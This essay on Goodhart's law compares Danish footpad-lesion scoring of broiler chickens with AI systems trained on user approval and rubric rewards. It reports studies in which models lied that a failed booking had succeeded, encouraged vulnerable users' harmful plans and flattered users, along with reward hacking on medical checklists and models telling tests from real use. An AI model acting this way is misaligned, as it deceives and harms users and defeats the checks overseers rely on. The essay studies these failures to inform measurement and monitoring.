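Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone with different aims exploits the measure, as residents of Hanoi did when they bred rats for the bounty.

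Manheim and Garrabrant note that the regressional and extremal kinds need only selection, whereas the causal kind needs an intervention. An optimizer that creates new states can therefore have problems that a charity choosing among existing farms would not. The optimizer also searches more widely. If one possible state in a million has a wildly misleading score, a charity that looks at 1,000 farms has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding one. An AI system that tries a million replies at random has a 63 per cent chance. Training also makes the search less random, because the system gives more replies like those that scored well. It can end up giving replies unlike any that existed when researchers validated the measure.

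### Chickens' feet in Denmark

Some animal welfare indicators have also been treated as targets. Browning and Veit describe how industry and policymakers came to favour low readings of stress hormones. Danish chicken farmers have faced a more direct incentive since 2002. Their chickens often stood on wet litter, where water and droppings produce ammonia that burns the feet. The burns, known as footpad dermatitis, range from slight redness to deep, infected wounds that make walking difficult.

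Lassen and Nielsen (2012) describe the Danish system in *Slagtekyllingers trædepuder* ("The footpads of broiler chickens"). At the slaughterhouse, inspectors take one foot from each of 100 chickens, half of them from the first third of the flock and half from the last third. Under the original rules, each foot scored 0 if undamaged, 1 for mild lesions and 2 for severe lesions, so a flock could score between 0 and 200. In 2002 the authorities acted only on scores above 120. They lowered this limit to 80 in 2003 and later to 40. Above the limit, an official veterinarian told the farmer to correct the problem, and worse or repeated results went to the regional food authority. Farmers risked fines or had to keep fewer chickens.

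The average foot-pad score fell from just over 90 in 2002 to just over 40 in 2005. Kyvsgaard, Jensen and colleagues also found a sharp fall up to 2005, followed by a minimal decline (*Temporal changes and risk factors for foot-pad dermatitis in Danish broilers*, 2013). In 2006 the authorities changed the score for a mild lesion from 1 to 0.5, as in Sweden. A flock with 40 mildly damaged feet and no severe lesions would have scored 40 before the change and 20 after. The change cannot explain the earlier fall, but anyone comparing later scores with those from 2002 has to allow for it.

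Many chickens' feet probably really did improve. Lassen and Nielsen interviewed ten farmers in 2011, and *Trædepudesvidninger hos slagtekyllinger* (Forkman, Lassen and colleagues, 2013) gives the final results of the same project. Farmers had dealt with dripping water systems and damp air, and some had bought straw-fired heating. Raising a flock takes only about 40 days, so a farmer could try something, see the result and adjust it for the next flock. Many farmers had at first resented the rules because they did not know there was a problem, but they came to accept the rules partly because they regarded sore feet as a genuine welfare problem.

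Farmers also had a financial reason to act, because slaughterhouses had found a market for chicken feet in China and began to pay farmers according to how damaged the feet were. Forkman and colleagues think the rules might have been less successful without this market. The market may also have helped keep the scoring honest, because a buyer who wants undamaged feet has a reason to check them regardless of the inspector's score.

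The ten farmers are not a representative sample, and other things changed during the same period. Denmark cut the maximum stocking density from 45 to 40 kilograms of chicken per square metre in 2005, according to Poultry World's *Danish broiler sector offers opportunities and problems*. The cut probably explains little of the decline, because it came at the end of the decline and Kyvsgaard and colleagues found only a weak link between density and lesion scores. They found clearer links with poor litter, winter and straw bedding. One would expect these links if the scores still reflected conditions in the barn after the sanctions began.

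### Healthier feet or more lenient scoring

For *Evaluation of the Danish footpad lesion surveillance in conventional and organic broilers*, Lund, Nielsen and colleagues (2017) collected 902 feet from conventional chickens and 897 from organic ones at a large slaughterhouse. They re-examined the feet in a laboratory, cutting into the footpads to see how deep the damage went, and compared their findings with the official scores. Agreement on severe lesions was 0.31 for conventional feet and 0.05 for organic feet, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers concluded that a large proportion of severe lesions go unnoticed.

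Agreement varied from flock to flock, so Lund and colleagues suspected a non-systematic bias, perhaps due to differences between individual inspectors. They do not suggest that inspectors had become lenient under pressure from farmers or slaughterhouses, although the findings might be read that way. They also thought the criteria too complicated for consistent scoring. Sweden had developed the scale for conventional chickens, and the lesions on organic chickens' feet differed in colour and shape. Some severe lesions are also hard to see. By eye alone, the researchers found three out of four of the severe lesions that their full method identified.

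The check took place at one slaughterhouse, long after scores had stopped falling quickly. If inspectors had always missed the same proportion of severe lesions, the scores would have been too low throughout, but the fall between 2002 and 2005 would still be real. Attributing the fall to lenient scoring would require evidence that inspectors missed a larger proportion in 2005 than in 2002.

If anybody kept photographs of feet from 2002, assessors who did not know the year could settle the question by scoring them alongside photographs from 2005. Researchers could also look at how flock scores are distributed around the limit of 40. Farmers can lower a flock's score by drying the litter, but they cannot control it to the exact point, so many flocks at 39 or 40 and very few at 41 would suggest that inspectors were adjusting scores to keep flocks within the limit.

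Measurements of conditions in the barn would also help, because farmers are not punished for bad results in them. They would have to cover air as well as litter. *A walk through the broiler breeder life* (Kittelsen, Vasdal and colleagues, 2024) found that foot lesions in Norwegian broiler breeder flocks were related to ammonia in the air, even though the litter in the production barns was dry. If lesion scores had fallen while ammonia stayed high, lenient scoring would become a more plausible explanation.

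Automated inspection could in future check the work of human inspectors. Teknologisk Institut, a Danish research organization, found that one such system could monitor far more feet from each flock, but first needed a reliable connection to the slaughterhouses' other data systems.

Sweden has a longer record, having made footpad scoring compulsory in 1994, according to The Poultry Site's *Welfare of Meat-Producing Poultry*. High scores there also lead to limits on how densely farmers may keep later flocks. Swedish scores fell too, mainly because inspectors recorded fewer severe lesions. Improvement in two countries is better evidence than improvement in one, but severe lesions are the ones Danish inspectors often missed, so lenient scoring could produce the same pattern in both.

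Comparing score levels across countries is harder. *Antimicrobial Use in Broilers Reared at Different Stocking Densities* notes that the European Union has no common system for scoring lesions. The two countries' chickens also differed in other ways. A survey published in 2003, *A comparison between leg problems in Danish and Swedish broiler production*, found that Danish chickens had more trouble walking than Swedish chickens of the same breed.

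Chickens also need more than healthy feet. Fødevarestyrelsen, the Danish food authority, reports that in a survey of 18 Danish flocks, 83 per cent of the birds had a definite walking defect, though not one that hindered movement. Researchers think fast growth and high body weight are among the main causes of poor walking. A farmer who faces sanctions for foot lesions has a reason to keep the litter dry but little reason to choose a slower-growing breed.

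On the present evidence, the Danish programme is more likely a partial success than a case of gaming. It shows that an indicator can remain useful as a target if the easiest way to improve it is to remove a cause of suffering. Farmers had few other ways to improve the score because they did not score the feet or choose which ones the inspectors examined.

### Training AI systems on approval

AI developers have also used approval as a target, and the results have been worse. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get positive feedback from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, labeled the ones the simulated users had especially liked or disliked, and trained the model on those labels.

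The model had received safety training and at first behaved well in almost all the tests, but within a few rounds it was behaving harmfully. In one setting, users asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see what had happened, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs, steal or be violent, and gave it good ratings if it encouraged them, so it learned to encourage them.

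Most real users would not reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Some simulated users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and their background descriptions contained hints of this. The rest were independent and gave harmful advice low ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognize them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions omitted the vulnerable users' gullibility.

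The model trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, so these tests did not reveal the problem. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75 per cent of the data, although they sometimes improved the benchmark scores. The researchers also had another AI system remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about the ticket and started talking users out of the trip.

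The experiment had no real users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. It shows what training can produce if a few people reward harmful answers, but not how many people do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real use. It analyses 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to find ones that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. A developer that trained on those ratings would reward some potentially harmful conversations.

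### When the system cannot tell who wants flattery

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked what happens if the model cannot see which users want approval. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and varied the proportion of these users from zero to 50 per cent. They then tested the model on 1,000 forum posts about personal disputes, the kind of material Cheng and colleagues used to study flattery. Forum readers had blamed the writer in half of the posts.

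When writers were at fault, the original model sided with them about 34 per cent of the time. Training without approval-seeking users left this figure roughly unchanged. Training with them raised it by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in their share of the training population. The trained model could still distinguish writers who were at fault from those who were not as well as before, but it was more likely to approve of both.

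Asking for honesty did not help much. Among writers at fault, approval rose by 11 percentage points for those who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and by 13 points for those who did not. The writers who asked had not wanted flattery, but they received it because other users had rewarded it.

When the researchers instead told the model during training what each user wanted, it approved of approval-seekers at least 96 per cent of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became less approving of other writers who were at fault. As in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, information about individual users determined who received the bad answers.

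Like Williams and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues relied on simulated users, and most of their experiments used one kind of model. They also examined six models that other developers had trained to be empathetic. Five of these were more likely than their original versions to approve of writers who were at fault and had asked for honesty. But those models differed from the originals in several ways, so the comparison can't show which difference was the cause.

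Sycophancy can develop before a model is trained on approval, however. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage in the training of three open models. Developers first train a model to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then to give answers that people prefer. By the end of the imitation stage, the models had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

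Yang and colleagues show that a model's flattery is not by itself evidence that someone optimized for it. But their result is compatible with that of Zhang and colleagues, who changed only the mix of users and found that approval changed too. The three open models went through ordinary preference training, which may have put less pressure on them than training directly on users' reactions would have.

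### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that rewarded the model in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI did not publish an experiment separating the effects of the changes, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs-up ratings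 contributed.

Before release, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

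The trial with users was hardly an independent check, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped to train the model. A model that has learned to win approval should do well in a test of approval. The experts' impressions were closer to a held-out indicator because, as far as its account shows, OpenAI had not trained the model to please those testers. Their impressions were vague but correctly suggested a problem.

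By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough of the model's behaviour in use to change its instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since said it will block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when users' ratings look good.

### Farmers and AI optimizers

Danish farmers and AI systems trained on approval both responded to a score, but they had very different means of raising it.

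| | Danish chicken farmers | AI systems trained on approval |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 40 days to raise a flock; average scores more than halved in three years | Harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training in Williams and colleagues' experiment |
| Range of actions | Mainly litter, water, air, heating and stocking density | Anything the system can say, including lies |
| Knowledge of the individual | One score for a whole flock, from 100 feet | The user's messages and, in some products, memories of earlier conversations |

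Because change was slow, the Danish authorities could tighten the limits in steps, and farmers had time to find out what worked. Software changes faster, which is dangerous if nobody is monitoring it but also makes mistakes easier to undo. OpenAI restored its old model within days, whereas breeders who had produced a line of stoical pigs might need several generations to reverse the change.

The range of available actions probably matters more than speed. A farmer who wants better scores has to change the chickens' surroundings, and most changes that improve the score also improve the feet. An AI system can change what a user believes as well as what happens to them. It may also behave differently under examination, whereas a chicken's foot looks the same whether or not anyone is inspecting it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that it has become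 more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

Harm is harder to find when whoever causes it knows which individuals would reveal it. Danish farmers manage many birds at once and, as Forkman and colleagues observe, tend to think about the average welfare of the flock. They do not know which 100 feet the inspectors will take, so they have to improve conditions for all the birds. A farmer who did know could give dry litter to those 100 chickens and leave the rest on wet litter. The model in Williams and colleagues' experiment had similar information, because it could use a user's background to predict how that user would rate harmful advice.

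## Whether several indicators together can withstand an optimizer

Agreement between several indicators is good evidence as long as nobody chose the situation for its scores. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system could take any of 10,000 actions. Of these, 1,000 would make a person happier and raise three happiness indicators, and another nine would raise all three by accident, without making the person happier. An observer who picks an action at random and sees all three indicators rise can be 99 per cent sure that it made the person happier, because 1,000 of the 1,009 actions that raise all three do so.

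An AI optimizer rewarded for all three indicators looks for the action that raises them most. If even one of the nine misleading actions scores higher than every genuine one, the optimizer will choose it. That could easily happen, because real improvements in someone's life are often slow and modest, and a misleading action does not have to improve anything. The indicators would then agree as closely as they did for the observer, but because the optimizer searched for an action that raises them.

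### Four actions and three rules

Tomas has moved to a new city and is lonely. An AI system tries to make him happier, using three indicators: the rating he gives his day each evening, how cheerful his voice sounds at dinner, and how long he sleeps. It can take one of four actions:

- Help him join a choir, where he will make friends.
- Flatter him until late at night, which he enjoys but which costs him sleep.
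- Recommend a sedative every evening, which relaxes him and helps him sleep longer but leaves him groggy and low the next day.
- Persuade him to stop looking for friends, so that he expects less of each day and rates it higher, although he becomes lonelier.

The table gives the change each action would cause, in points. All the numbers are invented.

| Action | Rating | Voice | Sleep | Average of all three | Lowest of the three | Average of rating and voice | Real change in happiness |
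|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join a choir | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.0 | 3 | 4.5 | +4 |
| Flattery | 10 | 6 | −1 | 5.0 | −1 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Sedative | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4.7 | 4 | 4.0 | −2 |
| Give up on friends | 8 | 2 | 1 | 3.7 | 1 | 5.0 | −3 |

A system that chooses by the average of all three indicators will flatter Tomas, because his high rating outweighs the lost sleep. It would also rank the sedative above the choir, and the only bad action it would rank below the choir is giving up on friends.

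Choosing by the lowest indicator works better against actions that raise some indicators but not others. Flattery and giving up on friends both do little or nothing for sleep, so they rank below the choir. But the sedative raises every indicator by at least 4 points, so the system chooses it.

Under the third rule, the developer rewards the system for the average of rating and voice, leaves sleep out of the reward, and blocks any action that makes Tomas sleep less. This blocks flattery, but the system then persuades him to give up on friends, which the check allows because his sleep improves by a point. If the developer required sleep to improve by at least 2 points, the check would block that action too, and the system would help him join the choir.

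The sedative would pass even the stricter check. The system recommends the choir instead only because it gets no reward for sleep, where the sedative has its largest effect. It would recommend the sedative if the choir had no places left, or if the developer had held out the rating or the voice instead of sleep.

No rule based on these three indicators alone can distinguish the sedative from real help. All three cover the hours between dinner and waking up, but the sedative does its harm the next day. A fourth indicator from the same hours would probably miss the harm too, while one question the next afternoon could reveal it.

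### Leaving out something people value

Even perfectly accurate indicators can be harmful targets if they leave out something that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved this in a mathematical model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In the model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, but limited resources eventually force trade-offs between them. The person gives a robot a fixed goal that covers only some of these attributes, and the robot maximizes its score on that goal.

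One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue (*A*), the quality of users' engagement (*B*), the diversity of the content (*C*) and the well-being of the community (*D*). The total value is

*U* = *A* + *B* + *C* + *D*

and limited attention and space on the page mean that

*A*² + *B*² + *C*² + *D*² ≤ 100

Community well-being is very hard to measure, so the designer rewards the system only for *A* + *B*. Suppose that *A* and *B* start at 1 and *C* and *D* at 7 (invented values), for a total of 16, and that none can fall below zero. Moving resources towards *A* and *B* raises the total at first, to a maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. But *A* + *B* is only 10 at that point and can still rise to 14.1. By then *C* and *D* are at zero, so the total is also 14.1, less than at the start.

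Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the robot's changes settle down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Their main theorem assumes, roughly, that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under that assumption, the robot will eventually push the person's utility below any given level, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every choice of *J* attributes and every method of optimization.

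The robot in this model produces real revenue and engagement, so better validation of those two indicators would not help. Similarly, a system that accurately measured Tomas's mood, sleep and friendships, but not his savings, could still let him spend all his money.

The theorem does not imply that every incomplete measure does harm. In the example, a system that stopped after the first part of the optimization would have done good. For harm to follow, the omitted attributes also have to compete with the rewarded ones. Danish chicken farmers who dried the litter to heal the birds' feet did not have to make the birds worse off in some other way.

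Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. In the first, the robot leaves all attributes omitted from its goal as they are, which is hard when nobody has listed them. In the second, the person keeps updating the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that these updates produce steady improvement if the robot wastes no resources, the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time people need to react, and the goal always covers the attributes that matter most at that moment. John and colleagues call this repeated replacement of measures the proxy treadmill, but in this model it is part of the remedy. It depends on the person understanding the current situation accurately, and an AI that talks to Tomas every day could influence which updates he asks for.

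### Averaging several scorers

AI researchers have tested the many-indicator approach by combining several reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), an early large experiment, compared single reward models with groups of five. In some groups, the five models shared their initial training on general text and differed only in their later training to predict human preferences. In others, the researchers trained each model separately from the beginning.

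In one test, a language model wrote up to 64 summaries of a forum post, and either one reward model or a group of five scored them to pick one. A larger reward model, used as the judge, rated the chosen summary above an ordinary one 85.3 per cent of the time when a single model had picked it, 87.3 per cent with five models that shared their initial training, and 90 per cent with five trained separately. Averaging the five scores usually worked about as well as any other way of combining them, and taking the lowest score was generally worse.

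The groups failed when all five models made the same mistake. An assistant trained on the average of five scores used lists in roughly half of its answers, although only about 8 per cent of the answers people had preferred contained one. Summaries became twice as long. When the researchers trained a model for factual accuracy instead, its summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

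Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the mathematics behind this. If *J* judges have errors with the same variance *σ*² and an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the error in their average score is

*σ*² × [1/*J* + *ρ*(*J* − 1)/*J*]

With independent errors, *ρ* is zero and the variance shrinks towards nothing as judges join the panel. With correlated errors it never falls below *ρσ*². The panel is worth only as much as

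*J* / [1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*]

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine AI judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 5.1 per cent of the items, or 51 cases, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

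Afrin and Shihab also proved that nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. If every judge gives long answers two points too many, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were two points better, so even close agreement among the judges doesn't show whether they share the error. Finding it requires evidence from outside the panel or further assumptions about how the judges err.

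A shared error does more harm when the search is wider. Afrin and Shihab showed that, if errors have light tails, there is an upper limit on how far the winning answer's score exceeds its quality on average. This limit grows with the square root of log *K*, where *K* is the number of answers searched, so going from 32 answers to a million only doubles it. The limit would not apply to errors with heavy tails.

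One experiment tested several rules for combining five scorers on 120 mathematics problems. A small model attempted each problem 32 times, and a perfect judge would have found a correct attempt for 37 per cent of the problems. Judging attempts by the average of their five scores found one for 10 per cent, by the lowest of the five for 11 per cent, and by the best single scorer for 7.5 per cent. The differences between these rules were too small to be reliable. Using all five scorers beat using one typical scorer by about 3 percentage points and reduced how far the scores overstated quality.

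*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from leaving out answers on which AI judges disagreed. The researchers trained a small language model to answer medical questions, with larger models as judges. The small model scored 0.257 on a medical benchmark before training, 0.296 after training with one judge and 0.338 with another, but only 0.307 when trained on the average of the two. When the researchers ignored the roughly 5 per cent of answers on which the two judges disagreed most, the score rose to 0.347. With a different pair of judges, they also gave more weight to the more confident judge, and the model scored 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge.

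The filter helped, but in a smaller test, ignoring slightly more or slightly fewer answers gave worse results than plain averaging. On science questions, the improvement over the best single judge was not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues add that biases shared by both judges remain, and that the filter may throw out cases in which only one judge has detected a danger. A similar filter would probably have stopped the system from flattering Tomas, since his rating and his sleep moved in opposite directions, but it would have let the sedative through.

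### Gains that hide a failure

Averages can also hide a severe problem behind good scores elsewhere. *Developing an Animal Welfare Assessment Protocol for Cows* describes a continuing dispute over weighted sums, because they can let good health make up for an unsuitable environment. The designers of Welfare Quality tried to prevent this with a scoring system that, as *Should the Contribution of One Additional Lame Cow Depend on How Many* explains, does not simply add up problems.

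The attempt was not very successful. *Using Expert Elicitation to Abridge the Welfare Quality® Protocol* cites analyses of the dairy cattle version in which the availability and cleanliness of water predicted 88 per cent of the overall classification, even though the protocol has dozens of measures. Lameness and deaths had a negligible effect. On those figures, a farmer who wanted a better classification could have gained more from cleaning the water troughs than from treating lame cows.

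*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same weakness in a medical chatbot under much stronger optimization pressure. The researchers trained a small model on health questions. An AI judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted sum. They then had an AI judge score the trained model on criteria that practising doctors had written and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer stated clearly that the patient needed emergency care.

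| How the researchers rewarded the model | Score on the kind of checklist used in training | Score on the doctors' held-out criteria |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum of separate criteria, with a limit on length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that count only if every criterion holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall judgement | 34.9 | 36.7 |
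| Rewritten groups that also list conditions for failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the sum raised the checklist score but halved the score on the doctors' criteria. The model had learned to make up for a missed decision by adding easy advice. When a user wrote that their baby had a fever, it replied with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' two criteria for that case. Making the answers 42 per cent shorter barely helped, so length alone was not the cause.

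Grouping the criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss. This resembles choosing by the lowest indicator, because a strong result on one criterion can no longer make up for a failure on another in the same group. But none of the rewards returned the model to its starting score on the doctors' criteria. The researchers also trained a model to imitate example answers from the same collection, without rewarding it for the checklist, and it scored 66.3. The material was therefore good enough to teach from, and did damage only when the researchers turned it into a sum for the model to maximize.

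Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a more accurate judge would not have solved the problem. They trained models with one AI judge and used a panel of three stronger judges from different companies only for evaluation. On medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent with a weak training judge and stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with a strong one.

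Even the strong judge produced a model that was worse overall. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of medical prompts when it compared answers using the checklist, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it compared them without the checklist. On seven-point scales, completeness improved by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90 per cent of the checklist's weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalized errors or padding. Mahmoud and colleagues present the link as a correlation, but it is close to what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts, since the qualities that the reward mostly left out got worse.

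### When a few indicators can stay reliable

Browning and Veit base their hope for a stable set of indicators on each indicator's causal link to welfare. This link is necessary but not sufficient. Happier people may sleep longer, but sedatives also lengthen sleep, and an optimizer will use whichever cause is easier to bring about. An indicator stays reliable as a target only if there is no easier way to raise it than improving welfare.

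Most of what improved Danish farmers' scores also helped the birds. The claim that well-chosen proxies stabilize is therefore credible for farms, at least while farmers don't control breeding and medication. It is less credible for chatbots, which have many more ways to raise an indicator.

The experiments with chatbots partly support choosing a few indicators instead of many. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two to five groups of criteria worked better than a long list that rewarded each item separately. But the groups still added up to one score, and the trained model still padded its answers to satisfy more of them.

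Before training a model, developers can test for ways to raise the reward without improving the answers. The same researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, edited them and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, and adding a needless high-risk test did not lower it at all. Developers could have predicted from these figures what training would do. An indicator meant as a target needs to pass Browning's validation procedure and also needs a test like this one, in which people deliberately try to raise it without improving welfare.

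### Indicators kept out of the reward

Training does not reward an optimizer for raising a held-out indicator. In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the score on an outside benchmark peaked at training step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training judge's score kept rising, so anyone watching only that score would have seen no reason to stop. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect such a gap. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers, and the researchers track the difference between the two scores.

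The assessor has to be truly independent of the optimizer. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used a judge from the same family as the training judge, it found the same kind of damage but less of it. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used two judges from other model families, neither of which had been given the checklist, to re-score a system trained on a combined reward, and the gains remained. The two judges disagreed on about 12 per cent of items, which suggests that neither simply duplicated the other.

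Independent assessors can also disagree too much to settle a question. In the science part of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one outside judge preferred the untrained model in 1 per cent of comparisons and another preferred it in 90 per cent. For human happiness, the assessors might be a doctor, a relative or a survey organization, and they may well disagree about how someone is doing. Their disagreement is still useful because it shows the developer that the training score alone is not a safe guide.

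A check is useful only if somebody acts on it, and acting on it lets some of its results influence the system. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a test people use to choose among candidates is no longer only a measuring device. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the best held-out score. If the scores contain normally distributed random error, luck will raise the winner's score by about 1.9 standard deviations on average.

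An analysis of more than 100 machine learning contests, cited in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), found little evidence of severe overfitting from this kind of reuse. Entrants had submitted repeatedly to the same leaderboard, but their scores mostly held up on fresh data. Developers can reduce the risk further by releasing less information. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes telling a self-improving system only whether each change has passed. Ten pass-or-fail results have at most 1,024 possible combinations, so they reveal far less about the test than ten exact scores would.

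This evidence is less reassuring for happiness than for the contests. Fresh data show whether a system was lucky with particular examples. But a chatbot that has learned how to get people to give high answers to a particular question about life satisfaction will get them from new people too, so surveying different people would not reveal the problem. Using a different question or another kind of evidence might.

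Delayed follow-up can provide a different kind of evidence. Asking Tomas the next afternoon would expose the sedative, and asking him after three months might show that he regrets giving up on friends. The colonoscopy trial showed that later answers are not always more accurate, so immediate and delayed reports should be used to check each other.

Follow-up answers would lose much of their independence if a developer trained the system on them, as Anderson and colleagues propose. The system would then be rewarded for anything that improved those answers, including complimenting the user the day before the survey. If the reward came from a second model that predicts the follow-up answers, the optimizer would search for conversations that this model overrates. The real answers could expose those errors, but only until the developer used them to retrain the predictor.

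A developer could train on answers collected after two weeks and reserve those collected after six months for checking. An outside organization could ask the later questions, choose their wording and report only whether the system had passed. To pass that check without helping Tomas, the system would have to change how he sees his own life for six months. A chatbot he uses once a week would probably fail to do this, but one he talks to every evening might succeed.
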